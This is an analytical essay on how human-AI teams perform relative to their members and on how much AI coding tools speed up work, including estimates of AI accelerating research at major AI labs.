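Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks as different as diagnosing a disease and predicting a house price, they converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For example, if the number of contradictions that contract reviewers find has a standard deviation of ten, a g of 0.5 means they find five more on average.

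| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

For the law firm, these averages would mean about six more finds than lawyers alone, but two fewer than the better of the lawyers and the model. Comparing teams with the better partner slightly understates how well they do, because luck inflates the higher of two noisy scores. But this bias can't explain why teams gained so much when people were stronger than the AI and lost so much when the AI was stronger.

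In over 95% of the setups, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. This fits the experiment in which people improved the AI's results on bird classification but made them worse on hotel reviews.

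The pooled results make it plausible that a team beats both partners while the AI is weaker than the person and falls behind once the AI overtakes the person. But they come from different people doing different tasks, and no team in them worked with a series of improving models. The kind of task also mattered. Teams had a loss when they had to choose between fixed options (−0.27) and a small gain when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though with only 34 results the gain could be due to chance.

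### Do these results apply to agents?

Most of the AI systems in these experiments offered advice on one case at a time. A person working with an agent might instead describe a program, leave the agent to write it, and then check the result. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average g against the better partner was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

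The same three researchers have since produced *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it included 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Teams again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without unusual experiments, the second difference shrinks to −0.20.

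The switch to generative AI has not made teams better than their best member on average. The two reviews don't show that the shortfall is growing, because their intervals overlap. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This is encouraging for agents, although the studies that divided the work may differ in other ways too. *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably includes few studies of agents from late 2026.

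Inexperience may explain some of the losses. In their reanalysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) linked better teamwork to telling people whether they had been right. They found that the typical experiment in the first review had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. When the AI explained its advice but people got no feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better partner (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but its interval included zero. The AI's explanations may help people only if they have had a chance to learn when those explanations are wrong. No experimenter in these studies gave feedback to only some participants, so the difference could have another cause.

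### A person who counts the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues also worked out how a team's results change as its AI improves if the person, like the doctor in their disease example, mistakes shared evidence for independent confirmation.

Suppose a lawyer and a model each estimate what a dispute will cost a client. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Experience with similar disputes gives both a starting estimate with precision 1. The lawyer's reading of the case has precision 2, and the model's has precision *a*. The lawyer already has 40% of the model's evidence, so the overlap is 0.4.

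Precisions from independent sources add up, so the lawyer alone has an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 2), or 0.333, and the model alone has 1/(1 + a). A lawyer who thinks the model's evidence is all new will weight the three sources in proportion to 1, 2 and a, which sum to T = 3 + a. If the sources really were independent, the team's error would be 1/T. But the lawyer's and the model's errors have a covariance of 0.4/2 = 0.2, which adds 2 × (2/T) × (a/T) × 0.2. The total is

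team error = (T + 2 × 0.4 × a) / T².

At a = 2, for example, T is 5 and the error is (5 + 1.6)/25 = 0.264. The last column of the table gives the error for a lawyer who knows how much evidence the two share and discounts it correctly.

| Model's precision (a) | Lawyer alone | Model alone | Team that double-counts | Team with ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
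| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.233 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.195 |

When a doubles from 1 to 2, the team's lead over its better member grows from 0.033 to 0.069. By a = 4, the team that double-counts is behind the model, although extending the earlier trend would give a lead of about 0.14. That team's error still falls at every step, so a study that compared only lawyers with and without AI would show steady progress.

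The model alone overtakes this team at a precision of about 3.6. If the lawyer stopped double-counting, the model wouldn't catch up until its precision reached 5, where it has all the lawyer's evidence (0.4 × 5 = 2) and the lawyer has nothing left to add. A forecast that depends on this crossover therefore has to account for how well people will have learned to use the AI, as well as how good the AI will be.

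Even ideal use of the model's conclusion loses some accuracy, because the lawyer can't tell which facts went into it. At a = 4, the lawyer still has evidence worth 0.4 that the model lacks. If the two could pool their evidence fact by fact, the error would be 1/(1 + 4 + 0.4), or 0.185, compared with 0.195 with ideal use. An AI system that shows what its estimate is based on could therefore improve a team's accuracy more than an equally accurate system that doesn't.

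Higher overlap makes double-counting more harmful. If the lawyer already had 80% of the model's evidence, a weak model with a precision of 1 would raise the lawyer's error from 0.333 to 0.350. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field and stays roughly constant as models improve, provided the models keep drawing on the same sources. If they are right, a forecaster could measure overlap with a current model and use it to predict how later models will affect the team. Overlap would change if the model gained access to new sources, such as the firm's email.

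The model describes one mistake in one kind of decision, and at a = 4 that mistake does very little harm. People also make other mistakes, some of them worse.

### How different the mistakes have to be

A team that has to choose between a person's answer and an AI's can gain only from cases where the two disagree. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32 questions, and someone who always picked the right answer would score 96. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they disagree on only about six, and perfect choices would score 83.

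Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, prove a stricter limit under certain assumptions about how confidence relates to accuracy. When the partners' errors are correlated above some level, no rule that combines their two answers and their confidence can beat the better partner. This is because partners who share blind spots tend to disagree mostly when both are guessing, so their confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Below that level, a team can beat the better partner, especially if one partner is good at recognising its own mistakes. The proof doesn't cover conversations in which the partners work out an answer that neither had before.

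The choice gets harder as the AI improves. Here is what happens on 1,000 questions if the person stays at 80% and the errors remain independent:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 160 (50%) |
| 95% | 230 | 40 (17%) |
| 99% | 206 | 8 (4%) |

With the best AI, the person has to find the eight cases out of 206 to overrule and accept the AI's answer in nearly all the others. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that if the AI is the better partner and the team only chooses between the two partners' answers, the team beats both partners exactly when people are right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI.

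People are often poor at choosing between their own judgement and the AI's. In the older experiment with fixed AI advice that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, participants got only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have had by always choosing correctly.

### Doctors with AI, and AI without doctors

Campagner and colleagues also applied their condition to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they kept an answer that differed from the AI's.

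| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
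| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In the four studies where the AI was better than the clinicians, the team did better than the clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. In the three where the clinicians were at least as good as the AI, the team did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures rejected the AI's answers too often. In the bleeding study, clinicians kept a wrong answer 649 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 75 times. The other three failures were similarly lopsided. This explanation fits the counts better than their own, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven studies, including all four failures, so clinicians' experience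 with real systems may differ.

Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the physicians with GPT-4 had submitted its answers unchanged, their median would have been 18 points above the other group's, instead of two.

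Telling doctors to defer more would be risky, though. In an experiment on mammograms that Margondai and colleagues also review, radiologists' accuracy dropped from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another radiology study, readers gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves, the mistake that Amin and colleagues model. Doctors can trust an AI too much on some cases and too little on others, so a single rule about how far to trust it won't fix both problems.

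As AI systems have improved, their lead over doctors has grown, but it is still unclear what doctors could add. In a 2025 Microsoft study, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and could not use search engines or ask colleagues. The study did not test physicians working with the system, so it doesn't show whether they would have raised or lowered its score.

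### A team that did better than both partners

Shops have to order stock before they know how much they will sell. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, turned this problem into a game for 69 people in a classroom. Each person managed three products with real sales histories, using a different arrangement for each. A conventional ordering algorithm gave advice in all three arrangements. Higher scores mean more profit.

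| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Person, with the language model's recommendation and reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision with the language model's help scored about 10% higher than the better of two baselines, a person with an algorithm's advice and the language model with the same advice. Because the "human alone" baseline already includes the algorithm's advice, it should be harder for the team to beat.

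An average like this can rise even if nobody does better than both the AI and their own unaided play, because weak players might copy the AI while strong players ignore it. Baek and colleagues couldn't check this person by person, since nobody played the same product twice, so they compared the distributions of scores. For example, if 80% of people would score 0.5 or less by using the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 30% score that low when they work with it, then at least 50% must have gained from working together. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of people gained, depending on the product. The average gain per person was clear for only one of the three products, and the estimate was slightly negative for the product on which the AI did best.

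The players made their corrections using much the same reasoning as the language model. They reacted to sudden changes in demand and remembered that blazers sell badly in summer. Some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit. The language model sometimes failed to detect this, and the players ordered more to compensate. A stronger model might detect the lost orders, so the players' advantage here could disappear quickly.

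When the language model made the decisions and people gave occasional guidance, which is the arrangement most like working with an agent, the team did no better than the language model alone. Baek and colleagues think that more frequent or better structured guidance could narrow the gap. Until someone tests this, the 10% gain is evidence about teams in which people approve each decision, and it may not apply when people supervise from a distance.

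### What happened to chess teams

Chess computers overtook people long before language models existed, so chess has an unusually long record of how human-computer teams do afterwards. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. People later called a player paired with a computer a "centaur". The largest centaur tournaments were eight "freestyle" events between 2005 and 2008, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

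At the first event, human help clearly mattered. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. The only unaided machine to get that far was "completely outclassed" by a grandmaster using a weaker machine. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two American amateurs with three computers. They were rated 1685 and 1398, ordinary for club players, yet they beat teams of strong grandmasters. Using chess computers well was evidently a separate skill from playing chess well.

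Eight years after Deep Blue's victory, people were still improving the play of machines that could beat them. In the pooled experiments, by contrast, teams generally did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. Freestyle players had chosen to compete, could practise for years and learned from every result whether their methods worked. Most participants in the pooled experiments had none of these advantages.

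The lead did not last. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that the engine Rybka, playing on its own, came first in the qualifying tournament of the sixth event, in 2007. Rybka had 32 processors, so its hardware may have mattered as much as the absence of a human partner.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider a move and can use engines, provides more recent evidence. Players used to win these tournaments by large margins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes a world champion who had 12 more wins than losses, and the winner of a 1996 tournament who had nine more wins than losses. But the blog 200 Open Games (2023) reports only one game in a recent tournament that a player won through better play. The tournament's winner came first largely because an opponent gave away a knight. In one count of games from a 2024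 qualifying event for the world championship, 136 were draws and one was decisive.

So many draws show that one centaur can rarely beat another, but they don't quite prove that the person adds nothing, because a small human improvement won't change the result if both sides have an engine that can defend any sound position. The blog's author doubts that a centaur is more than very slightly stronger than its engine. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which features a leading American correspondence player, gives a more favourable account, describing research into openings as joint work between people and engines.

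In centaur chess, where a person and chess engines play as a team, the person's main contribution was often to decide which engine to follow when two disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that engines became so strong that this no longer made sense. Choosing between engines became useful again when new ones worked on very different principles, but a program now makes the choice.

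Chess is only a partial guide to contract review or research. Both players in chess see the whole board, and the rules settle who has won. A person has no private information to contribute, so as engines improved, they could eventually cover everything the person knew. Engines can also play millions of games against themselves and learn from every result. Finding planted contradictions is fairly similar to chess, since all the text is available and someone can check the answers, but advising a client on whether to sign is much less similar. Chess gives good reason to doubt that people will always be needed to choose between AI systems' answers, but it is weak evidence about work in which people also decide what the answer should achieve.

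### What most of these experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI saw the same case, and the researchers already knew the right answer. Vaccaro and colleagues included only studies with separate scores for people, AI and teams, so their analysis left out tasks that either the person or the AI couldn't do alone. Someone who expects people to remain useful could argue that the experiments removed most of what people contribute, such as goals, private information, physical action and accountability.

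Private information is the easiest of these to put into the double-counting model. Suppose the lawyer has more information that the AI can't get, so that the overlap is 0.25 instead of 0.4. At a = 4, the team's error is (7 + 2)/49, or 0.184, which is still lower than the AI's 0.200 even though the lawyer double-counts. The AI alone does better than the team only once its precision passes about 5.3. But the team keeps this advantage only while the information stays private, and a lawyer who learns by phone that the client plans to sell a subsidiary can type that into the AI's instructions.

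Setting goals is a more durable contribution, because a client can decide which risks are acceptable without being better than the AI at anything. Margondai and colleagues distinguish this from checking the AI's output, which takes skill that people may lose if they stop practising. They cite a study of experienced doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. Critics point out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that only 19 doctors took part. But if the effect is real, a forecast that assumes the lawyers will still find 80 contradictions by themselves in 2031 may be too optimistic.

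People can remain essential because they do physical work, even if they have no advantage in judgement. For example, surgeons might still operate after AI has mastered diagnosis. The team's result would then also depend on the surgeon's skill at operating, so a test of diagnosis couldn't predict it. The speed of such work also depends on the part that AI doesn't do.

A law that requires a human signature for accountability keeps people involved whether or not they improve the result. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, which concluded that people largely can't do what these policies ask. They suggest auditing oversight by planting known errors in the AI's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The law firm could do this by adding a few false contradictions to the 2031 model's list and checking whether the lawyers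 remove those and keep the real ones.

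## How much does faster work on one part speed up a whole project?

Suppose the law firm takes ten hours to advise a client on a set of contracts. Its lawyers spend five hours looking for contradictions and five on everything else, such as phoning the client and writing the advice. If a model makes the search ten times as fast, the search takes half an hour and the whole job takes 5.5 hours. The firm then does the job about 1.8 times as fast.

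The other five hours are a bottleneck, a part of the work that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, and people now call the formula Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the original time that goes into the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part gets, then

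speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the work that speeds up | Part is 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Even an instant search would only double the firm's speed. Once the search takes half an hour, speeding it up another tenfold saves 27 minutes. A tool that cut an hour from the phone calls and drafting would save more than twice as much.

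### Complements and substitutes

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. But an AI researcher who can write code ten times as fast may write much more of it and run analyses that used to take too long. Economists work out the value of such changes with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of different kinds of work into a total value.

The effect of faster work on one part depends on whether the kinds of work in the project are complements or substitutes. Complements are worth more together, so a researcher who has plenty of code but no time to think about the results gains little from more code. Substitutes can replace each other. For example, a researcher might run a hundred quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

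The simplest common production function is Cobb-Douglas. If C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI, research output is

Y = C^β × O^(1−β).

If the amount of code grows M-fold and the other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. In METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests, β is one half.

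The constant-elasticity (CES) function is more general:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The new symbol σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily one kind of work can replace the other. The two are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. If coding gets g times as fast and researchers divide their time in the best possible way, their output grows by a factor of

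U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

When σ is zero, people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and this formula becomes Amdahl's law. The table shows what happens to researchers who spent half their time coding and can now code ten times as fast.

| σ | Share of time they now spend coding | Amount of code | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 9% | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
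| 0.5 (complements) | 24% | 4.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 91% | 18 times | 5.5 times |

A forecaster who knows only that coding is ten times as fast can therefore defend any estimate of the project's overall speedup from 1.8 to 5.5 times. But the amount of code also differs from row to row, so measuring it gives good evidence of which row is right.

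### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

The amount of code Anthropic merged per day rose eightfold between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In July Kwa used this rise to estimate how much more research each person was producing. The estimate is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it. In this estimate, an uplift of 2 means AI helps as much as doubling every researcher's speed on every task would.

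Kwa assumes that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, which was roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. With Cobb-Douglas, an eightfold increase in code then raises research output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa repeated the calculation for other values of σ:

| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
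|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes because researchers can end up with eight times as much code in two ways, and both are worth about the same. If code and other work are complements, extra code is worth little by itself, so researchers move their time elsewhere. They then produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code and other work are substitutes, researchers move most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code.

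The close agreement is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, raising σ by a small amount changes the logarithm of U at a rate of

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M].

This is zero when ln M equals 2, or M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happened to be 8. If code output reached 30 times the old level, the same formulas would give 3.5 for a σ of 0.5 and 8.5 for a σ of 2. Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, so the method may soon lose this advantage.

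The share of time that went into coding matters much more. An eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of exactly 2 if that share was a third instead of a half, and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share but keeps it at a half throughout.

### What the extra code is worth

In all these figures, a line of code from 2026 counts the same as a line from 2023. Kwa considers several ways the 2026 line might be worth less.

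AI may speed up work on routine code more than work on code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold speed-up on low-stakes code goes with a threefold speed-up on high-stakes code. For plausible mixtures of the two, research output then rises by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7.

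AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 in the model with two kinds of code. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level. That is reasonable, but Kwa also points out that researchers who produce code very fast may stop reading it, which could make it more bloated.

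Another possibility is that researchers now write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. For example, METR staff have made a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa argues that such code must have some value. If people willingly spend an hour with AI on something that would take 25 hours by hand, they presumably think the result is worth at least an hour of their normal work. Each of those 25 hours would then be worth at least 4% of a normal hour. This assumes that people spend their time sensibly, and Kwa concedes that some may be coding with AI because it is fun.

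Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, agrees that a doubling is plausible but gives these problems more weight. Rush estimates that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and roughly half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. If coding is half of the work, that gives an uplift of only 1.6.

The quality of the code also affects what Anthropic's figure can show about σ. If work had to be done in fixed proportions, researchers with no help on the other half of their work would never want more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore rules out fixed proportions only if the code is worth writing. A commenter on the forum version of Kwa's post described a team that can now test product ideas in code more easily but finds good ones about as often as before. Such a team could produce eight times as much code while its real output stayed close to what Amdahl's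 law predicts.

Kwa also gives reasons the estimate could be too low. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work even 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate for coding agents alone. By Rush's numbers, fairly modest discounts would bring it below 2, so it seems safer to treat 2.5 as the middle of a wide range.

### Faster researchers and faster research

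AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers don't produce more of it. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If each researcher becomes 2.83 times as productive and computing power stays the same, the whole company's research goes 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. To double the pace, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do over 90% of the coding.

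This may explain why Anthropic's own estimate was lower. In April 2026 it wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa's 1.8 is also below two, so the estimates may differ mainly because they measure different things. Anthropic had not published its method, so Kwa could not check this. An earlier Anthropic risk report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) thought was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

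Anthropic's estimate has since risen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the company's report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

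Kwa adds that a threshold based only on AI's contribution leaves out growth in computing power. Computing power is tripling each year, which multiplies research effort by about 1.6 under Greenblatt's formula. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's contribution alone had doubled its speed.

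METR's November assessment of Anthropic measured more directly how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone sped up progress by a factor of around 1.7. That is close to Kwa's 1.8, but the interval is wide enough that the true figure could be quite different.

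The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models, because the public ones alone could reflect a single jump. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, but much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

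### Why a time horizon isn't a speed-up

In the January note for METR, Kwa explains that forecasters can't calculate such figures directly from a model's time horizon, though many would like to. They would need to know how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, which requires detailed data such as screen recordings.

A simple model shows how much these habits matter. Suppose a programmer hands every task to an agent and repairs the result if the agent fails. The average time per task is

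prompting + waiting + checking + (chance of failure × time to repair).

Two hypothetical programmers, Ana and Ben, have tasks that would each take four hours by hand. Ana spends 15 minutes prompting, 15 waiting and 30 checking, and starts from scratch if the agent fails. Ben spends 5 minutes prompting, does other work while the agent runs, and checks the result in 10 minutes with good automated tests. The tests also show him what went wrong, so he can repair a failure in an hour. The odds of success are again assumed to equal the horizon divided by the task length.

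| Agent's horizon | Chance of success | Ana's average time | Ana's speed-up | Ben's average time | Ben's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | 252 minutes | 0.95 | 63 minutes | 3.8 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 180 minutes | 1.3 | 45 minutes | 5.3 |
| 16 hours | 80% | 108 minutes | 2.2 | 27 minutes | 8.9 |
| No limit | 100% | 60 minutes | 4 | 15 minutes | 16 |

With the same agent, Ben gains four times as much as Ana. At a one-hour horizon, Ana would work faster without it, much like the developers in METR's first trial. The horizon grows 16-fold from the first row to the third, but both programmers become only 2.3 times as fast. Even a perfect agent can't make Ana more than four times as fast, because she still spends an hour on each task prompting, waiting and checking.

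The model probably overstates the benefit of long horizons, because it keeps the repair time constant. Kwa warns that a better agent may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each repair takes longer. But Ana could also learn Ben's habits. Forecasts based on a horizon alone leave out both effects.

### OpenAI's agents finish more tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) provides some of the evidence needed for such a conversion. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

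Success has doubled, but OpenAI's research hasn't necessarily become twice as fast. If Ana's tasks took three hours by hand and she worked as before, using the March agents on all of them would have lost her about 10% of her time. With the October agents, she would be about 15% faster than by hand. If Ben's repairs took a quarter as long as the task, he would go from 3.6 times as fast to 4.6 times.

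Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Ana could gain by writing the inference code herself and handing over only the monitoring, which would make her 1.8 times as fast on those tasks. The average of 46% therefore understates what agents can do for someone who knows when to use them. But it may overstate how much of the research they could do, since staff choose which tasks to hand over.

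The same report suggests that the bottleneck may have moved. The forum writer Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads its charts as showing about eight times as much code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that these figures should make people doubt METR's finding about Anthropic, because a similar company with similar models should have a similar speed-up.

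That is a fair reason for caution, but the number of experiments per researcher doesn't measure the pace of research either. If computing power limits how many experiments OpenAI can run, AI could still help researchers choose better ones or learn more from each. We would expect a flat count if computing power is the bottleneck, and Kwa's calculation already allows for that by reducing 2.8 to 1.8. The count would be stronger evidence against a speed-up if progress in OpenAI's models had also stopped accelerating, but its pretraining results suggest it has not.

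### Google's report and its chief's remarks

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research, with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

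On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, seemed to say something different. According to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster launch schedule, but did not claim that the process runs without people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November.

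The two statements are compatible if AI does a large share of the work but the overall pace depends on something else, as we would expect from Amdahl's law. AI could also have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Four releases in five weeks may mean that Google now packages its progress differently, since a company can release several versions of one advance. Still, it is hard to see how AI could be a major factor in unusually large recent gains without speeding up progress at all. Things may have changed since the October report, but an executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured trend, so it shouldn't outweigh the report until Google publishes newer figures.

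The difference between Google and Anthropic is harder to explain away, because both results concern how fast a company's models are improving. Anthropic may use AI more effectively or have started from a slower pace. The two companies also use different indexes, and METR's estimate for Anthropic falls as low as 1.1 under some analysis choices. Most of this evidence is consistent with either a modest acceleration at both companies or a large one at Anthropic alone.

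### More code, but few extra releases

Outside the AI companies, we can also measure how much software is released and downloaded. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

If coding activity rose by the full 180%, to 2.8 times its earlier level, Cobb-Douglas with coding at half of the work would predict 1.7 times as many releases. The actual figure was 1.3 times, which fits a coding share of only about a quarter. With that share, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would make its researchers 1.7 times as productive, compared with 2.8 times if coding were half of the work.

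This doesn't refute Kwa, because making a release differs from doing AI research, and a count of releases misses improvements in what each one contains. The 180% figure is also the top of a range, and a smaller rise in coding would imply a larger coding share. But the study gives reason not to assume that extra code turns into finished products at the rate a convenient value of β implies. Downloads are further limited by how much time people have to try software, which faster coding doesn't increase.

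### Will the bottlenecks stay where they are?

Everything so far depends on which parts of the work AI doesn't speed up, and that can change. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

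Suppose the law firm's 2031 model still makes the search ten times as fast but also halves the time for phone calls and drafting. The ten-hour job then takes three hours, and the firm works 3.3 times as fast. A model that made the search instant and did nothing else would only double the firm's speed. But if the client takes two weeks to answer a question, neither model will get the advice out much sooner.

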